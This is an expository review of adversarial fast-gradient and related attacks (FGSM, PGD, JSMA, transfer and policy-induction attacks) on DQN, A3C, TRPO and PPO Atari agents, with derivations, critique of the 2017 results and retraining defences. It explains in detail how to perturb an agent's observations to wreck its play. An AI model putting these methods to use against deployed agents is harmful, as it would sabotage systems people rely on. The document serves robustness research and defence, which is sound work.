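# How DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO Atari agents fail under fast-gradient attacks

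## Atari agents and the fast-gradient attack

An Atari agent is a program that plays games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, using little more than the screen image and the score. Researchers build these agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts by playing more or less at random and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. The approach drew wide attention after *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) showed that one network design, used unchanged on seven games, could beat all earlier methods on six of them.

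An adversarial attack on a trained agent changes only the network's input, not the game or the network's weights. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice and are chosen to make the agent play badly. Of the widely used attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation, a single gradient calculation per decision. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested FGSM on agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C and found that it hurt all of them, the DQN agents most. How to interpret this ranking depends on how each kind of network produces an action and on exactly how the attack changes the input.

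### From four frames to one action

The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale, shrink it to 110 by 84 pixels and crop it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives the last four processed frames as a stack. This stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers is the agent's observation. The agent picks a new action only on every fourth frame and repeats the old one in between. In Space Invaders the team used every third frame, because the blinking lasers were invisible at four. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches the same image reduction and four-frame history.

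The 2013 network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (16 filters of 8 by 8, then 32 of 4 by 4). These are followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units and an output layer with one number for each legal action, of which there are 4 to 18 depending on the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives example code for a larger variant with three convolutional layers and 512 units, but the same form of input and output.

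Huang and colleagues used the 2013 network for all three algorithms, which makes the algorithms easier to compare. The original TRPO agent for Atari had only 33,500 weights, against roughly 680,000 in the 2013 design, so a difference in fragility between agents with these two networks could have come from size alone.

The reward at each step is the change in the game score. During training, algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, typically 0.99, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. For evaluation, researchers add up the undiscounted rewards from one episode. An attacker wants to lower this total, called the return, which Huang and colleagues report as an average over ten episodes. DQN training also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that a single learning rate works for games with very different scoring. The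 outputs of a DQN network therefore estimate discounted sums of these clipped rewards, not game points.

### How the training algorithms differ

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a value-based method. For an observation s and an action a, the network outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a): an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training compares this estimate with a slightly better informed one, made of the reward r that actually arrived plus the network's best estimate for the next observation s′, and reduces the squared difference:

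(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

The updates use random samples from a memory of the last million frames, which breaks up the correlation between neighbouring screens. During training, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10%. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues kept 5% random moves in their evaluation, while Huang and colleagues treat the trained agent as fully deterministic. The network outputs no probabilities, and the loss contains no entropy bonus. Many later studies use Double DQN, which computes the training target with a second network, or Dueling DQN, which splits each Q-value into the value of the situation and the advantage of the action. Both still choose the action with the highest Q-value.

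A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains the action choice directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) describes a network with two outputs that share all earlier layers. The actor output passes through a softmax, which converts its numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one, and gives a probability π(a|s) for each action. The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, so it needs no separate rule for exploration. The critic output, V(s), estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. After at most five actions, the algorithm computes the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. It then shifts the weights along the gradient of log π(a|s) multiplied by the advantage, which makes actions that turned out well more probable.

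This process can settle too early on a single action per screen. To discourage that, Mnih and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the objective, equal to β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. On Atari they set β to 0.01. With six actions the entropy cannot exceed 1.79, so the bonus is at most 0.018 per step, a weak incentive to spread probability across actions. A2C is the synchronous version of the same algorithm, in which parallel copies of the game wait for each other before each update.

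TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also outputs softmax probabilities and samples from them. It limits the size of each update because a policy gradient gives a direction in which to change the weights but not a step size, and one step that is too large can ruin a good agent. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) maximise the expected advantage of the new policy subject to a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They set the limit at 0.01, and Huang and colleagues kept that value. The objective has no entropy term. The trust region restricts how much the probabilities for the same screen change when the weights change, so it does not cover an attack, which changes the screen while the weights stay fixed.

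PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limits how far each update changes the policy, but by a simpler method than TRPO's. Its objective, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), multiplies the advantage of the action taken by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding movement of that ratio beyond a band around 1. On Atari the band starts at 0.9 to 1.1 and narrows to zero width during training. At the start, therefore, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than a tenth does not increase the objective further. The ratio can still leave the band, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating clipping as a hard trust region. Some limit is still necessary. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped objective reached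 an average normalised score of 0.82, the best result with a penalty on the KL divergence was 0.74, and the objective with no limit scored −0.39. On Atari, PPO makes three passes over each batch of 1,024 decisions and adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, the same as A3C's. Its network outputs action probabilities, and the agent samples from them.

Wu, Mansimov and colleagues introduced ACKTR in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (2017). It is an actor-critic method that combines a trust region with a computationally efficient approximation of the objective's curvature, applied to both actor and critic.

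Policy-gradient agents normally sample their actions during training, but an evaluator can instead have the trained agent take its most probable action. This choice changes what an attack must achieve. If the agent always takes the top-scoring action, a perturbation has no effect until it changes which action ranks first, and then the agent chooses wrongly every time. A sampling agent loses some reward on average whenever probability shifts to a bad action, though it still sometimes takes the right one.

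### Deriving the attack

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who were studying image classifiers. Their starting point is a plain linear function, g(x) = w · x, where x is the input and w a list of weights. Add a perturbation η to the input and the output changes by w · η = Σ wᵢηᵢ. Suppose the attacker may change each input value by at most ε, the budget. Each term of the sum then depends on its own ηᵢ alone, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one: raise the input by ε where the weight is positive, lower it by ε where the weight is negative. In one line,

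η = ε · sign(w)

and the output rises by ε Σ |wᵢ|. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, that is ε · m · n. The budget per pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels.

A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input one can approximate it by a linear function. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on input x with correct answer y. For small η the loss is roughly J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where ∇ₓJ, the gradient, lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. The gradient takes the place of w, and the same argument gives

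η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, the fast-gradient perturbation is exactly the worst one within the budget. For deep networks it is an approximation, but it often works. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a maxout network, a type of deep classifier, to 89.4%.

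The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes a pixel with a tiny influence as much as one with a large influence. Huang and colleagues also tried two other perturbations of comparable size. The ℓ2 version moves the input along the gradient, scaled to length ε√n, so influential pixels change more than others. The ℓ1 version allows a total change of εn and concentrates it on the few most influential pixels, pushing each to its minimum or maximum. In one of their Pong examples, this drew a second, false ball.

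### A loss for a player without labels

Against an image classifier, the attack increases the loss for the correct label, but a game screen has no such label. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plays well and treat its preferred action k as the correct label. The loss J is then the cross-entropy between the network's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all weight on k, which equals −log π(k|s). Raising this loss makes the agent less likely to choose k.

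The loss does not depend on the score, so it does not steer the agent towards the most harmful move. It also treats a frame on which nothing is at stake the same as the frame before the ball reaches the paddle. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), who attack DQN, A2C, PPO and ACKTR agents in *Minimalistic Attacks*, defend the general shortcut of attacking the action instead of the return. They argue that if the original action was the best one, forcing another leads to a worse outcome. This argument depends on the agent playing well, since a mediocre agent may lose little, or even gain, when an attack changes its action.

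For A3C, TRPO and PPO the recipe works as it stands, because their networks output probabilities that vary smoothly with the input. DQN breaks it. If one writes the DQN agent's behaviour as a probability distribution, the top action has probability 1 and all others 0. The cross-entropy against the top action is −log 1 = 0, and it stays exactly 0 when the pixels change slightly, because the same action remains on top. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input, and FGSM has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues get round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax when they compute the attack:

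p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

This corresponds to a softmax temperature of 1, the temperature being a number by which one may divide the Q-values first. The agent itself never uses these probabilities and goes on taking the action with the highest Q-value. Working out the derivative shows what the attack now does:

∇ₓJ = Σ p(b) · (∇ₓQ(s, b) − ∇ₓQ(s, k))

The sum runs over all actions b. Each term pushes another action's Q-value up relative to that of the preferred action, and actions with higher Q-values get more weight. When there are only two actions, one term remains, and the gradient has the same sign as the slope of the difference between the two Q-values. The formula also suggests a weakness, because p(b) shrinks towards zero for all the other actions when the preferred action is far ahead. Qu and colleagues likewise added a final softmax layer to their DQN networks to make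 them comparable with the policy-gradient ones.

Computing the perturbation requires the victim network's weights, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can train a separate agent on the same game, compute the perturbation on that agent and apply it to the victim. This is called a transfer attack.

### How tiny changes add up

Take an agent whose network has 28,224 inputs, and consider the difference between its outputs for the best and the second-best action, the action gap. Suppose that the gradient of this difference has an average absolute value of 0.01 per input. (The figure is only for illustration.) An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.001 can then shift the difference by about

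28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28

If the preferred action led by 0.2, the agent now makes a different move. The attacker needs a budget of about 0.0018 to change the move when the lead is 0.5.

If the same changes of ±0.001 have random signs, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of the remaining shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. When every gradient entry has size 0.01, that shift is 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224 ≈ 0.0017. Changes of the same size whose signs match the gradient produce a shift √28,224 = 168 times as large, though the ratio is somewhat smaller for real gradients, which are uneven. This is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack and a poor defence when added during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, and FGSM still fooled them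 on 86 to 90% of images.

The calculation assumes that the network behaves linearly over the whole step. Goodfellow and colleagues thought modern networks were linear enough for this to explain why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by counting how many linear pieces a network has along a given line through its input space. The original and perturbed images lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. FGSM still works in practice, but the ε · m · n estimate is a first approximation, and the true shift for a given screen may be well above or below it.

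*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several short steps instead of FGSM's one and recomputes the gradient after each. Each step moves every input by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, the same limit as in FGSM. The attack usually starts from a random point within that limit. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets, not from games. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*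 (2025) notes, and withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that an agent is robust. PGD requires one gradient calculation per step at every decision of the game.

### Budgets and pixel scales

The meaning of a perturbation budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. Screens store brightness in 8 bits, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level equals 1/255, or about 0.0039. Other networks use different scales. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack on a photograph classifier, ε = 0.007 corresponds to one brightness level on that network's scale, but would be nearly two on the 0 to 1 scale. To avoid this confusion, later papers often state budgets as multiples of 1/255. For instance, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) test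 agents on a set of newer games with PGD at up to 5/255, or about 0.02.

A perturbation of ε = 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.255 of one 8-bit brightness level. A pixel with brightness 100 becomes 0.3922 after division by 255, and the attack raises it to 0.3932. Converted back to the 8-bit scale, that is 100.255, which rounds to 100. The same rounding removes the perturbation at all 28,224 inputs. Any budget below half a level, about 0.002, is also lost if the software rounds to the nearest whole number. A perturbation this small can work only if it is added after the image is converted to decimals and before the network's first layer. The attacker therefore needs write access to the agent's memory and cannot deliver the attack by tampering with the console's video signal.

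Even at larger budgets, the usual set-up gives the attacker more power than altering the screen would, because FGSM perturbs the whole stack of four frames at every decision, including the three older ones. Each frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so it can carry four different perturbations in turn, three of them added after it was on the screen.

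## The 2017 comparison of DQN, A3C and TRPO

Huang and four colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University published their comparison in February 2017. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN, A3C and TRPO, then had each trained agent play while an attacker altered its observation before every decision. They tested both white-box and transfer attacks.

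### Four games and sixty training runs

Pong is the simplest of the four games. The agent moves a paddle up and down against a built-in opponent, and the first side to score 21 points wins, so the return (points won minus points lost) runs from −21 to 21. In Space Invaders the agent slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. In Seaquest it steers a submarine that shoots sharks and enemy vessels, picks up divers and has to surface for air. In Chopper Command it flies a helicopter to defend a convoy of trucks against enemy aircraft. Huang and colleagues wanted variety and mention that Chopper Command and Space Invaders contain several enemies at once. All of these games except Chopper Command were among the seven in the 2013 DQN paper.

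The games also differ in how many actions they offer. Seaquest and Chopper Command use all 18 combinations of joystick and button, while Pong and Space Invaders use six. In Pong, the fire button does not move the paddle, so only three of the six actions have different effects. An attack that switches a Pong agent from "up" to "up and fire" therefore does no harm.

All the agents used the small 2013 network. The TRPO agents trained for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and the A3C agents for 200 iterations of a million steps, or 200 million steps each. If a step is one decision lasting four frames, each of these agents saw 800 million frames, or about 154 days of play at the console's normal speed. Training one of them took 1.5 to 2 days on a rented Amazon machine with 36 virtual processors and no graphics card. A3C ran 18 copies of the game in parallel, with a learning rate of 0.0004. The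 DQN agents trained for two days on a different type of machine with a graphics card. Huang and colleagues give the length of a DQN epoch, 100,000 steps, but not the number of epochs.

The study trained five agents from different random starting weights for each of the 12 combinations of game and algorithm, 60 in all. It attacked at most three per combination, or 36 in total, chosen from those that came within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations had fewer than three qualifying agents, and A3C on Seaquest had only one.

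They attacked each agent at several budgets with the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions of FGSM, and averaged every return over ten episodes.

### What the white-box attacks did

An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, cut the agent's return by half or more in many cases. Returns dropped significantly for every game and training algorithm.

Halving an agent's return removes more of its lead over random play in some games than in others, because random play scores differently in each game. The table shows how much of the lead is lost, using the scores that Mnih and colleagues measured in 2013 for random play and their DQN agent on seven games. The figures are only illustrative, because Huang and colleagues trained their own agents, whose scores were different.

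| Game | Random play | DQN agent, 2013 | Half the DQN return | Share of the lead over random play lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | 10 | 25% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 852.5 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 290.5 | 72% |

A Pong agent that loses half its return still wins comfortably, while a Space Invaders agent that loses half has lost most of what it learned. Percentages of the original return also stop being useful when a Pong score is negative, since a fall from 20 to −20 is a loss of 200%.

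OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that the five researchers wrote with Jack Clark later the same month, describes how, under attack, a Pong agent moves its paddle down when it should go up and a Seaquest agent has trouble spotting enemies. The second description is an interpretation, because the network has no separate enemy detector to check and an observer sees only that the submarine fails to react.

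The three norms did unequal damage at the same ε, and the linear approximation behind FGSM shows why one should expect this. Write g for the gradient of the loss and n for the number of inputs. For small perturbations the three attacks raise the loss by roughly

ℓ∞: ε · Σ |gᵢ|

ℓ2: ε · √n · √(Σ gᵢ²)

ℓ1: ε · n · max |gᵢ|

For any gradient, the second amount is at least as large as the first, and the third at least as large as the second. They are equal only if all entries of g have the same size. An attacker gains more by concentrating the budget on a few pixels when the network's decision depends more heavily on them. The ℓ1 formula somewhat overestimates the effect, because no pixel can go beyond black or white. Once the most influential pixel reaches its limit, the attack has to move on to the next.

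At ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 attack can change the inputs by a total of 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28. That is enough to turn 28 inputs, one in a thousand, from fully black to fully white. These changes survive rounding to 8 bits, and a person could see them. Huang and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks caused the largest drops in performance of the three attacks, and they suggest using them when the attacker need not stay hidden. The linear formulas do not guarantee this result, because changing a pixel from black to white goes far beyond the range in which a linear approximation is reliable.

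### Where DQN did worse

The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C and TRPO agents, most clearly under ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues did not rank A3C against TRPO.

Chopper Command was the exception among the four games. Agents trained with each algorithm lost a significant part of their return under attack, but the DQN agents did not do clearly worse than the others. The reason is unclear. Chopper Command has several enemies on screen, like Space Invaders, and 18 actions, like Seaquest, and the DQN agents did clearly worse in both of those games. The four games show at most that DQN's disadvantage depends on the game.

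The gap between the algorithms also depends on the attack budget ε. With ε = 0 there is no attack, and with a large enough ε every agent scores near the game's minimum, so the algorithms can differ in robustness only at values in between. This may partly explain why DQN's disadvantage showed mainly under ℓ∞, the weakest of the three attacks at a given ε, though Huang and colleagues do not discuss it.

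### Attacks computed on a different agent

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of transfer attack. In transfer across policies (a policy is a trained agent's rule for choosing actions), the attacker knows the game, the training algorithm, its settings and the network design, but not the victim's random starting weights, and uses another agent trained the same way. In transfer across algorithms, the attacker also doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings, and uses an agent trained with one of the other two algorithms.

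The comparison covered every pairing of qualifying agents. With three agents per algorithm, one game gives 18 ordered pairs within the same algorithm and 54 across algorithms. Where only one agent qualified, as for A3C on Seaquest, there are no pairs within that algorithm.

Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed on the victim did the most damage, those computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm did less, and those computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did the least. In most games, even perturbations from a different algorithm lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε.

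A small calculation shows why a larger budget can make up for missing knowledge. Suppose all entries of the victim's gradient have the same size, and a perturbation from another agent has the right sign at a share q of the inputs. The inputs with the right sign raise the loss and the others lower it, so the attack keeps 2q − 1 of its white-box strength. If q is 0.6, that is 20%, and the attacker needs five times the budget for the same effect. If q is 0.5, the perturbation does no better than random noise. (Real gradients are uneven, and agreement on the influential pixels counts for more than agreement on the rest.)

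The ℓ1 attacks were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, ℓ1 perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed on the victim. Huang and colleagues don't explain this. A plausible reason is that an ℓ1 attack changes only a few places on the screen, so it can transfer if both networks are sensitive to those places. In Pong, an ℓ1 attack can draw a second ball, and any network that has learned to follow the ball is likely to respond to it. An ℓ∞ attack instead relies on the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes, whose signs depend much more on the details of the individual network.

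A transfer attack requires the attacker to train only one agent, which took two days or less on the machines that Huang and colleagues rented. They suggest that attackers might one day use real objects, for example by painting marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car. The ℓ1 perturbations come closest to such marks, since they change few pixels by a lot. But in the Atari tests the attacker computed a new perturbation for every decision and could alter all four frames in the stack, which isn't possible with paint on a road.

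The transfer results also bear on whether the A3C and TRPO agents were sturdier or only gave the attacker a less useful gradient. OpenAI's post illustrates the problem with a hypothetical image classifier that is changed to output only the most likely class. The attacker then learns nothing from the gradient, as with DQN's choice of the top action, but every image that fooled the classifier before the change still fools it, and a transfer attack can find such images. OpenAI calls this false protection gradient masking and says its typical sign is that perturbations borrowed from another model succeed where a direct attack fails.

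For DQN, the softmax that Huang and colleagues added restored a usable gradient. Gradient masking in the A3C or TRPO agents would have made them look more robust than they were. White-box attacks were generally stronger than transferred ones, which is evidence against masking but doesn't rule it out, since masking may weaken a white-box attack without making it weaker than a transferred one. All the white-box results come from a single gradient step, and a multi-step attack such as PGD would have been a better check.

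### How much weight the ranking can bear

There is strong evidence that all three kinds of agent are vulnerable. The performance losses were large and appeared in all four games, and a better attack could only increase them. There is much less evidence that DQN agents are more vulnerable than the others.

If a game had three DQN agents and three A3C agents, and the algorithm made no difference, every DQN agent would still lose more than every A3C agent one time in 20 by chance. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose which three of the six agents are DQN, and only one of them picks the three most fragile. On Seaquest, which has one A3C agent and at most three DQN agents, this would happen by chance at least one time in four.

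Several games together could make a stronger case. If Pong and Space Invaders both showed such a clean split, and the one A3C agent on Seaquest also did better than three DQN agents, the probability of getting all three results by chance would be 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/4, or 1 in 1,600. This holds only if the splits were clean, and Huang and colleagues give no significance test that would show whether they were.

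One can also ignore the individual agents and look only at which algorithm did worst on each game. If that were a matter of chance, a given algorithm would come last on at least three of the four games with probability

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9

Any of the three algorithms could have been the unlucky one, so the chance that one of them stands out in this way is 3 × 1/9, or one in three. This estimate is too pessimistic in that it ignores how large the differences were, but it does show that four games are very few for ranking algorithms by counting only which came last.

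Averaging over ten episodes also adds noise. If returns vary from one episode to the next by 40% of their mean (an assumed figure), an average of ten is uncertain by about 13%, and the difference between two such averages by about 18%. A loss of half the return is well outside that range, but a modest difference between two algorithms could be noise. The ten episodes may also have been less informative for DQN than for A3C and TRPO. Without added randomness, an Atari game unfolds identically if the player makes the same moves, so a DQN agent that always takes its top action would repeat one game ten times unless something varied the starting position. Huang and colleagues do not mention such variation in their description of the set-up. A3C and TRPO agents sample their actions, so their ten games differ anyway.

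Using more agents and episodes would not remove the problem that the code for the three algorithms came from three sources. For TRPO, the team used a parallel version of the implementation in rllab, a research toolkit. For DQN and A3C, they adapted published code by others. The A3C code was *async-rl*, by a GitHub user called muupan, who confirmed some of the settings and implementation details by e-mail with Dr. Mnih, the lead author of the A3C paper. This makes a serious departure from the original A3C less likely, but the three programs could still differ in details that papers leave open, such as how to set the initial weights. Any such difference could look like a difference between algorithms. Separating the two would require at least two implementations of the same algorithm, or one code base for all three.

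The amount of training probably differed as well. To match the other agents' 200 million steps in two days, the DQN agents would have needed to make and learn from 1,157 decisions a second. The 2016 A3C paper lists eight days on a graphics card for a standard DQN run, which covers 50 million decisions. If the DQN code that Huang and colleagues used ran at a similar speed, two days would cover about 12.5 million, a sixteenth of what the A3C and TRPO agents had. The experiment did not vary the length of training within an algorithm, so it does not show whether longer training makes an Atari agent more or less fragile.

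The rule for choosing agents required a score within 80% of the maximum, but does not make clear whether that was the best score for the algorithm or for the game. If it was the best for the algorithm, the agents may have played at quite different levels before any attack. An agent that scores only a little above random play can lose few points under attack, so it would look robust on a graph of returns. The rule also covers different amounts of play, since ten training iterations are ten million steps for A3C and one million for TRPO.

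These doubts concern the cause of the difference more than its existence. It is quite possible that the DQN agents in this experiment were more fragile than the others because of their code or shorter training, rather than value-based learning itself. Huang and colleagues call the difference interesting and leave it unexplained.

No independent study checked this ranking at the time. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), submitted to the same workshop, covers only A3C agents playing Pong, so it does not compare algorithms. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, reports that DQN agents were more susceptible than TRPO and A3C agents, but omits that the difference was clearest for one norm and on three games.

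## Other early attacks on DQN and A3C agents

Three other groups attacked game-playing agents in 2017. Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent on Pong. Behzadan and Munir, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked DQN agents on a custom version of Pong. Lin, Hong and colleagues, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked both kinds of agent on five Atari games, so only their results bear directly on the ranking of DQN and A3C. The other two studies are still useful because they compare FGSM with random noise, vary how often the attacker strikes, and follow an agent's fragility through training.

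### FGSM against random noise

Kos and Song shrank each Pong screen to 42 by 42 greyscale pixels, so one frame has 1,764 values, a sixteenth of the 28,224 in the usual four-frame stack. They trained the agent until it had reached the best possible reward for a number of episodes. They then altered every frame it received, using either FGSM (ε = 0.001 or 0.005) or random noise, which added a number drawn between 0 and β to each pixel.

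Noise with β up to 0.02 barely affected the agent's play, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely degraded it. FGSM worked with a maximum change of 0.001 per pixel, 20 to 50 times smaller than the noise needed. The gap may be wider, because 0.001 was the smallest budget tested.

Under the linear approximation, the gap between FGSM and random noise should be even larger. Noise drawn evenly between 0 and β has a standard deviation of about 0.29β. If all gradient entries have the same size, β has to be about 145 times ε before this variation shifts the network's outputs as far as FGSM does on 1,764 inputs. The harmful level of noise would then be near 0.15, not 0.05, though real gradients are uneven, which narrows the gap. The noise also brightens the screen. At β = 0.05 it does so by 0.025 on average, or about six brightness levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1, and the agent had never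 trained on brighter screens. Part of the damage at β = 0.05 may therefore come from the brightening, in which case the experiment understates FGSM's advantage over pure noise.

### Retraining under attack

Kos and Song then let the agent continue training while they perturbed every frame with either noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε = 0.001 or 0.005). Afterwards they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The retrained agents withstood FGSM at some values of ε, including values much larger or smaller than the one used in retraining. Retraining with FGSM seemed to work better than retraining with noise, though Kos and Song call these results preliminary.

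Training with noise partly protected Kos and Song's agent, whereas the digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy images remained easy to fool. This may be because Goodfellow and colleagues used noise of the same size as the attack, while Kos and Song used noise 5 to 100 times larger. By the same rough calculation as above, noise with β = 0.1 shifts the outputs about as far as FGSM with a budget of 0.0007, so the agent trained on disturbances nearly as strong as the weakest attack.

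Later in 2017, Behzadan and Munir ran a similar experiment with DQN in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They trained agents on Atari Breakout and Pong until the score had nearly levelled off. From then on they perturbed each observation with probability p, using FGSM at up to 0.004, about one brightness level. With p = 0.2 or 0.4, the score fell and then recovered. With p = 0.8 or 1, it had not recovered when the experiment ended. The agents that recovered played almost as well as ordinary agents on clean screens, and better when FGSM altered every frame.

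Behzadan and Munir attribute the delay before recovery to DQN's memory of past frames. Perturbed frames have to build up in this memory before the random training batches contain enough of them to change the agent's behaviour.

Kos and Song attacked every frame and the A3C agent still recovered, whereas the DQN agents did not recover under the same schedule. The two experiments used different inputs, perturbation budgets and training times, any of which could explain the difference, so the results are at most weak evidence that A3C adapts better.

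Both studies tested the retrained agents only with FGSM. Kos and Song themselves warn that attacks based on slower optimisation might still succeed.

They also mapped how the agent's chosen action changes around a single frame. They took a flat slice through the space of possible images, with one axis along the FGSM perturbation and the other in a random perpendicular direction, and coloured each point by the action the agent chose there. The map was fragmented, with small movements along either axis switching the action, even after they merged the Pong actions that have the same effect.

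Retraining did not smooth the map and seemed to break it up further, which is a reason to doubt that the retrained agents were robust in general. If the regions for different actions still lie close together, a better search than one gradient step may well reach one of these regions.

The map has two weaknesses, however. A3C samples its actions, so Kos and Song drew seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. Where two actions are almost equally likely, this produces speckle even if the network's probabilities vary smoothly. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, for example, the less likely action is the most common of seven draws 39% of the time. The map also covers only one frame.

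### A DQN agent sampled during training

Behzadan and Munir wrote their Pong game in Python instead of using the Atari emulator. Their DQN agent received four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels and chose among three actions: up, down and stand still. After about 1.5 million training steps, which took 16 hours, it won 51% of the time against a simple scripted opponent. After two weeks it won more than 80% of the time.

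They measured how often an attack changed the agent's preferred action, not how much it lowered the score. They saved the network at regular intervals during training and tested each saved copy on 100 observations drawn at random from the agent's memory. They compared FGSM with JSMA (Jacobian saliency map algorithm), which alters only the few pixels that influence the output most. JSMA changed the action on all 100 observations at every stage of training. FGSM's success rate, at a fixed perturbation size, fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training.

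This result matters for the comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose DQN agents probably trained for less time than their A3C and TRPO agents. If longer training makes a DQN agent harder to fool with FGSM, some of DQN's apparent fragility may have come from shorter training. At one point per 100,000 observations, 1.5 million observations would lower the attack's success rate by 15 points.

The evidence is thin, though. A success rate measured on 100 observations can be off by several percentage points, Behzadan and Munir do not state the FGSM budget, and their agent still played poorly after the first 16 hours. The success rate also measures changed actions, which do not always lower the game score. JSMA still succeeded every time, so longer training may have made the agent harder to fool with a single gradient step without making it much more robust.

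To test transfer, they trained another Q-network of similar design on the same stored experience and attacked it with perturbations computed on the original network. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on the new network, though with 100 observations that rate is uncertain by about nine points either way. The test was easier than that of Huang and colleagues, whose agents had each gathered their own experience. The 70% therefore probably overstates how well attacks transfer between separately trained DQN agents.

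The paper's main attack targets an agent that is still learning. The attacker first trains a DQN agent to lose at Pong by reversing the sign of the reward. For a transfer attack, the attacker also trains a copy of the victim on the frames the victim receives. At each step, the attacker uses JSMA to find a perturbation that makes the copy prefer the losing agent's action, and shows the perturbed frame to the victim. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended.

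### Attacking only some frames

Instead of attacking at every decision, as Huang and colleagues did, Kos and Song tried three cheaper schedules, all with FGSM at 0.001:

- Attack every tenth frame and leave the nine in between alone. This did little damage. An agent that sees nine clean frames after each wrong move has time to bring its paddle back.
- Compute a new perturbation every tenth frame and add the same one to the next nine frames. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame.
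- Attack only when the critic's estimate for the original frame is above 1.4. This did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, although the number of attacked frames was about the same, 120 per episode against 125.

Reused perturbations succeeded, so an attacker does not need to compute a new gradient for every screen, which cuts the computation by nine tenths. Neighbouring Pong screens are nearly identical, so a perturbation computed on one is likely to work on the next few as well. Kos and Song did not test how long a perturbation stays effective, and it might stop working sooner in a game where more of the screen moves.

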